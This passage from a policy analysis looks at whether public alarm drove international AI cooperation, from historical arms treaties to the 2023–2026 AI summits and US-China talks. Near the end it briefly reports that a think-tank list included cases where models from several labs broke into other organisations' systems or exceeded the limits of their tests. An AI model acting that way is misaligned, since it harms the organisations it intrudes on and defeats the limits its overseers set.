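| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Strong | Japanese petitioners and India | Fallout, the Cuban crisis, China | Binding, but tests went underground |
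| Biological weapons, 1972 | Weak, mostly about chemical weapons | Britain, then Nixon | Little military value | Binding, no inspections, Soviet cheating |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | Very strong | Forsberg and peace groups | Reagan thought it would favour Moscow | No agreement |
| US-Soviet missile treaty, 1987 | Strong until 1983, then weaker | West Germany and Reagan, then Gorbachev | Pershing II, Soviet costs, Reagan's beliefs, politics | Binding, with inspections, until 2019 |
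| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Strong in the US in the 1970s | Chemists | Health, and equal rules for industry | Binding, and stronger over time |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Weak | Governments | Fear of attack, falling military value | Binding, with inspections |
| Landmines, 1997 | Strong | Charities, then Canada | Civilian victims, stigma | Binding, without the US, Russia or China |
| Climate, 1992–2015 | Strong, but strongest after 2015 | Scientists and governments | Cost of giving up fossil fuels | Targets that countries need not meet |
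| Nuclear ban, 2017 | Weak in nuclear-armed states | Charities and non-nuclear states | Nuclear powers rely on their weapons | Binding, without any nuclear power |

Public pressure is clearly not necessary for every binding treaty, since governments agreed on Antarctica without it. But that agreement is weak evidence against ControlAI's narrower claim, which is about a ban that would require countries to give up a great deal. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger evidence against it, although governments were giving up weapons they had come to value less. None of these cases shows the leading powers giving up something they badly wanted, with or without public pressure. The claim that such a sacrifice needs pressure therefore hasn't been refuted, mainly because there is so little evidence to test it against.

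Public pressure is not sufficient either. The freeze campaign had a simple demand that 72% of the public and one of the two main parties supported, but it failed to get a freeze.

The best-supported claim is that public pressure helps. It made Eisenhower and Reagan take up subjects sooner than they otherwise would have, and without it there would probably be no landmine treaty. Pressure seems to work best when the remedy requires little sacrifice from the main powers and ends the harm that people can see. It does much less to solve the rest of the problem, which is why nuclear testing continued underground.

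### How AI differs

AI has produced few visible victims of the kind that moved people in these campaigns. The Lucky Dragon's crew were in hospital, and landmine survivors could testify to parliaments. The attack on Hugging Face was real, but it produced no victims like these. Campaigners might do well to look for a measurement, like the one taken from milk teeth, that lets ordinary people see a danger growing before it has killed anyone.

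They may also have less time. The test ban came nine years after the Lucky Dragon incident, and the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs. Nuclear tests changed little between 1954 and 1963, but AI can change a great deal during a negotiation. MIRI's proposed limit of eight top chips from 2024 would have to fall if developers learned to do more with fewer.

The superpowers owned their missiles and could order soldiers to destroy them, but private companies build most advanced AI. The ozone treaty is a closer comparison because it also restricted what private companies could make, but it is an optimistic one. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell something else to the same customers, whereas more powerful AI is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

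Verification may be the largest difference between earlier arms treaties and one on AI. Aircraft could pick up the debris of a nuclear test thousands of kilometres away, and inspectors could watch a missile being crushed. An AI model is a file that someone can copy in secret. Inspectors could count chips and visit data centres, which are large and use a lot of electricity, but they would also need to know what the chips were doing. If they could not find out, a country could break an AI treaty in secret, as the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for almost 20 years without its public knowing.

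## AI summits and US-China talks, 2023 to 2026

AI diplomacy is only three years old, but journalists have followed it closely enough that we can date most of its steps. On the whole, governments did not agree to more when people became more worried and to less when the worry faded. We would expect that pattern if public alarm caused cooperation.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the first AI summit in June 2023, eight days after researchers and company heads had warned that AI posed a risk of extinction. The warning was one of his reasons, but he also told a London technology conference that month that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. A week before the summit, he said extinction was not a risk that "people need to be losing sleep over right now". He may have been trying to calm worried voters, but he was not presenting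 the summit as something they had demanded.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration and asked Yoshua Bengio to lead an expert report on the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. Sunak invited China against the wishes of some in his own party, including his predecessor, Liz Truss. China signed the declaration but was not part of the smaller group of governments and companies that reached an agreement on the second day on testing models before release.

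The hosts of the next two summits volunteered at Bletchley, so nobody had to campaign for them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on AI safety. Ministers from a larger group promised to work together to define when a model's risks would become severe. China took part but did not sign. Companies also made their safety commitments at Seoul, so this summit arguably achieved more than Bletchley did. Yet the South Korean public is among the least worried about AI in the world.

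President Emmanuel Macron wanted the Paris summit of February 2025 to attract business, and he announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement that called for inclusive and sustainable AI but contained little about catastrophic risks. The United States and Britain refused to sign. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government complained that the statement was vague about global governance and had too little about national security.

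India hosted the next summit in February 2026. Its government wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI, and it made safety the subject of one of seven working groups. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration on spreading those benefits. AI companies promised to share data on how people use their products and to test their models in more languages. Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, told delegates that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

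| Summit | Main theme of the governments' text | Did the US sign? | Did China sign? | Place on the ladder of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Advanced AI could do serious harm | Yes | Yes | Joint statement |
| Seoul, 2024 | Shared thresholds for severe risks | Yes | No | Joint statement and company pledges |
| Paris, 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | No | Yes | Joint statement |
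| Delhi, 2026 | Sharing AI's benefits | Yes | Yes | Joint statement and company pledges |

The number of signatures roughly tripled between the Bletchley and Delhi summits, but the summits did not achieve a stronger form of cooperation. The United States and China both signed in Delhi, though by then the text committed them to very little on safety.

### Why safety lost ground

The summits' names changed with their subject. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. Days after the Paris meeting, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June, and the international network of such institutes did the same in December.

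Public concern did not fall in the same way. In Pew's polls, Americans were about as worried about AI in 2025 as in 2023. American polls are an imperfect guide to British or French opinion, but there is no obvious sign that Europeans became less worried in the 15 months between the Bletchley and Paris summits.

A change of leaders explains part of the shift. Sunak left office in July 2024 and President Joe Biden in January 2025, and the new American government saw safety rules as a handicap in a race with China. But this can't explain what happened in Paris, because Macron was president throughout. France had its own AI company, Mistral, to promote, and had already pushed for lighter European rules on AI models in late 2023. Three weeks before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. Governments that had thought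 themselves too far behind to compete now had more reason to invest.

The growing number of countries attending probably mattered too. Twenty-eight countries met at Bletchley, most of them rich or technologically advanced. Many of the governments that came to Delhi had little prospect of building a dangerous model and were more afraid of being left without AI. It is easier to get 88 signatures on an agreement to share AI's benefits than on one that limits what a few countries can build.

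Campaigners can fairly cite this as evidence that cooperation depends on public pressure. People were worried about AI, but few voted or protested over it, so leaders did not suffer politically for dropping safety. However, Sunak had taken up safety in 2023 under hardly any more pressure than Macron faced in 2025, which suggests that leaders did not need much pressure to put safety on the agenda, even if more might have kept it there.

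### The United Nations and China's new organisation

Officials and experts also started the work on AI at the United Nations. Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body in October 2023. A year later it recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on AI, excluding its military uses. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

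The first UN dialogue, open to all 193 member states, took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the panel produced its first report that summer. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) places both among a series of meetings where the US and China, the two leading AI powers, moved further apart.

The dialogue ranks on the ladder as a meeting that will recur. The panel could matter more in the long run if it gives governments a shared view of the dangers, as experts did for nuclear arms control. The obvious precedent is less encouraging: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up in 1988.

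China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, China and 28 other countries agreed at a conference in Shanghai to establish it there. According to Quartz (2026), Xi Jinping used the conference to present China as the leading advocate of open-source AI. He promised training programmes for developing countries and criticised governments that put their own security above that of others, a remark listeners took to refer to American limits on chip exports. Quartz describes the organisation as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led group of 35 countries meant to secure the supply of chips and minerals for AI.

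The Shanghai organisation is a standing body, so it ranks roughly level with a standing channel. But the ladder ranks how much countries have agreed to, regardless of whom they agreed with. China is the only leading AI power in its organisation, and the United States is the only one in Pax Silica, so neither group can assure either country that the other is holding back. Public demand seems to have had nothing to do with either group. Each government wanted allies and offered them technology or trade in return.

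### How the US-China talks began

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The first round, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that China naturally saw any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap".

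The delegations were also mismatched, according to Brookings, with American technical experts meeting Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady its relationship with the United States, much like earlier talks on climate change, while the Americans saw them as a matter of national security.

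In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, Peru, that human beings should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this the two countries' first substantive joint statement on the dangers AI poses to national security. Biden had two months left in office and his party had just lost the election, so he had little to gain or lose with voters. The agreement was small, but it is a clear example of cooperation that did not depend on public pressure.

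Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks and that they did not seem very interested. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration. Its end caused no outcry, and few voters can have known it existed.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was very good at hacking. Within weeks, American officials were quietly discussing a new channel with China. They told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both Washington and Beijing had prompted the discussions. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had met the heads of America's top banks and come away frightened by how vulnerable they were. TechCentral reports that officials worried about criminals or terrorists using Mythos to disrupt the financial system, and that the Treasury was working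 with the 11 largest banks to fix weaknesses. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, said many Chinese engineers were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair" because they lacked the chips to match it.

On 10 May a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication with China on AI, though its form was "yet to be determined". China's foreign ministry had been more guarded on 7 May, telling a reporter who asked about possible talks that it had no information, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Trump and Xi met in Beijing a week later. On 19 May the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

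Officials and experts spent the summer working out what to discuss. A scholar quoted by AI Safety in China called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic". She preferred narrow steps, such as exchanging methods for testing AI, running joint exercises and setting up a way to communicate about incidents. One of her reasons was that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Both governments later took up parts of her list.

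On 21 July, five people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the talks would take place in September. In *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, Chen (2026) called them a significant outcome of the May summit. Trump confirmed the plan on 23 July (Asia Times, 2026). Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told Reuters that the two sides would probably try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Chen, 2026).

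By 4 September the talks were less than three weeks away, and Bessent was due to lead the American side (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic four days later, so the alarm that followed his resignation cannot have caused the talks.

### The Washington summit

President Trump at first dismissed the alarm, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, as the Associated Press reported. The same day, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) observed that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for his coming summit with Xi.

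The promised AI talks took place first, during trade negotiations. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) says economic officials discussed a communication channel on 20 September. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their eighth round of trade consultations, alongside tariff cuts and an extension of their trade truce (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). The ministry evidently did not count the Geneva talks, which were held under Biden and outside the trade negotiations.

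Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. That morning Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi, however, said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described these remarks as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

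The results came out after Xi had left. The American version was a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese version was Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Both give the incident channel and a dialogue that would meet again by November as the main results.

The two texts differ on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence" throughout, as it did again in November. If the governments couldn't describe even that agreement in the same way, they will probably find it harder to agree on what an incident is.

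Kratsios soon wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). His position had hardly changed since the Delhi summit, although the public mood had shifted.

The summit also produced agreements unrelated to AI safety. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists a two-month extension of the trade truce, Chinese purchases of American coal, and a planned memorandum on communication between the two armed forces in a crisis. It reports no major breakthroughs. The incident channel looks like part of a general effort to keep disputes from escalating, and the military memorandum would serve much the same purpose for ships and aircraft.

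### Shenzhen and the missing November round

Trump softened his tone after the midterm elections, in which his party lost Congress. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. This is the best sign in this sequence that voters influenced what he said. He could also have been preparing for his next meeting with Xi, which was two weeks away.

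On 10 November, Bessent said he expected that meeting to advance the new dialogue, and the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

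The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account covers AI in one sentence, after trade, drugs, migrants and online fraud, and includes no comment on AI from Trump.

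In public, by contrast, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for cooperation. Yet Trump told NBC the same day that he and Xi both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He admitted that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)), so the agreement doesn't oblige either side to do anything.

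The next day Bessent reported the more specific agreement on keeping humans involved in military decisions, and called it one of the main achievements of the trip. The Chinese account does not mention the military. Xi's words about human control are compatible with what Bessent said, but much vaguer. The Lima meeting produced a joint statement, but for Shenzhen there is only one side's description of a conversation. Bessent also said, in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

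It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due. No public report of a separate round seems to have appeared since, and the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention one. Officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, or both governments may have decided that the presidents' conversation was enough. They may also have postponed the round until mid-December, when Trump and Xi are to meet again in Miami. Neither government has published any result from a November round.

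By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what would happen after one. The table separates what each side wanted before Coxon's resignation from what happened afterwards.

| Subject | Before 8 September | Afterwards | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks between governments | Agreed in May | Held in September, then made regular on paper | Meeting, possibly becoming a standing channel |
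| Incident channel | US officials wanted a channel in May | Agreed in September, with no public rules | Standing channel |
| Exchange of testing methods | Chinese experts proposed it | Bessent expected it in November, with no published result | None yet |
| Human control of weapons | Joint statement on nuclear weapons in 2024 | Wider agreement, according to Bessent | Joint statement for nuclear weapons, a meeting for the rest |
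| Slower AI development | Neither government proposed it | Trump rejected it | None |

### What brought the two governments together

Fear of hacking best explains why the talks began. The Trump administration had ignored the subject for more than a year, then took it up within weeks of the announcement of Mythos, and its officials said Mythos was the reason. Both governments had more to worry about over the summer. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' systems or exceeded the limits of their tests. The list also includes a Chinese model, Kimi K3, so officials in Beijing who had called runaway AI theoretical in 2024 now had an example from their own country.

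This also fits what the governments agreed on. A channel for incidents is useful to two countries that fear misreading a cyberattack, but it doesn't address jobs, schools or electricity bills, which worried voters more.

Trade bargaining explains the timing and setting of the AI talks. They took place within the trade consultations, under the same American minister. The presidents wanted their three meetings that year to produce results, and a dialogue on AI was an easy result to deliver. China also had a particular interest in chips. Around the time of the Beijing summit, the United States cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's second most powerful chip, according to TechCentral.

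But trade does not explain why the two countries chose AI, when they could have announced more cooperation on almost anything. If China hoped that talking about safety would win it better chips, it was disappointed, because the Americans tightened the chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Americans kept the channel while taking away something China wanted more, which is a reason to think they wanted the channel for its own sake.

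Company leaders had some influence, mostly before September. By May, the people in the industry who most feared superintelligence had told the administration that talks with China were essential. Two industry sources told the Los Angeles Times that insiders were advising the administration to seek narrow deals on specific risks, like the one on nuclear weapons, instead of a sweeping agreement. The administration did roughly that, although it may have preferred narrow deals anyway.

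In September the companies asked for much more. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were on the guest list for the state dinner with Xi, so they had better access to the two presidents than any campaigner. Yet the summit adopted neither Dario Amodei's proposed slowdown nor Altman's one-page deal. The outcome was roughly what the companies had advised in the spring, when the public was paying much less attention.

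Public alarm therefore played a small part at most. It came after the presidents had agreed to talk, officials had set the month and the Americans had said they wanted a channel. Trump also did not act as if he were giving way to voters. He called their fears a hoax and told them on the morning of the summit to expect no change. The White House then published the agreement late on a Friday night, as Berkowitz reported, when few people read the news. The hour may mean nothing, because the visit had only just ended, but Trump would presumably have announced the channel himself if he had thought it would win him votes.

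Politicians may already have been reacting to voters in May, but there is little evidence of this. The officials who explained the talks spoke of banks, hackers and Chinese misunderstandings, and Aalok Mehta, an expert in Washington, said that month that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. Still, polls in March had found that most Americans were concerned about AI, and an administration facing midterm elections had reason to pay attention to them.

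The alarm may still have improved the September result. In July, Triolo expected the first meeting to produce little more than some shared definitions. By the end of September the two governments had a regular dialogue and a channel, at least on paper. Their ambitions had risen in those two months, possibly because of the summer's incidents or because the presidents wanted a successful visit. But the alarm also made AI one of the main subjects of the summit, so it would have been awkward for either leader to leave without any result on it.

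Public attention could matter more from now on. The Geneva channel disappeared in 2025, and no one had to defend the decision. Its successor is better known, so a president who abandoned it would at least face questions from journalists and Congress. This kind of pressure requires people to notice when something fails to happen, which is harder than reacting to a frightening post. The November round was a first test, and hardly anyone seems to have asked what happened to it.
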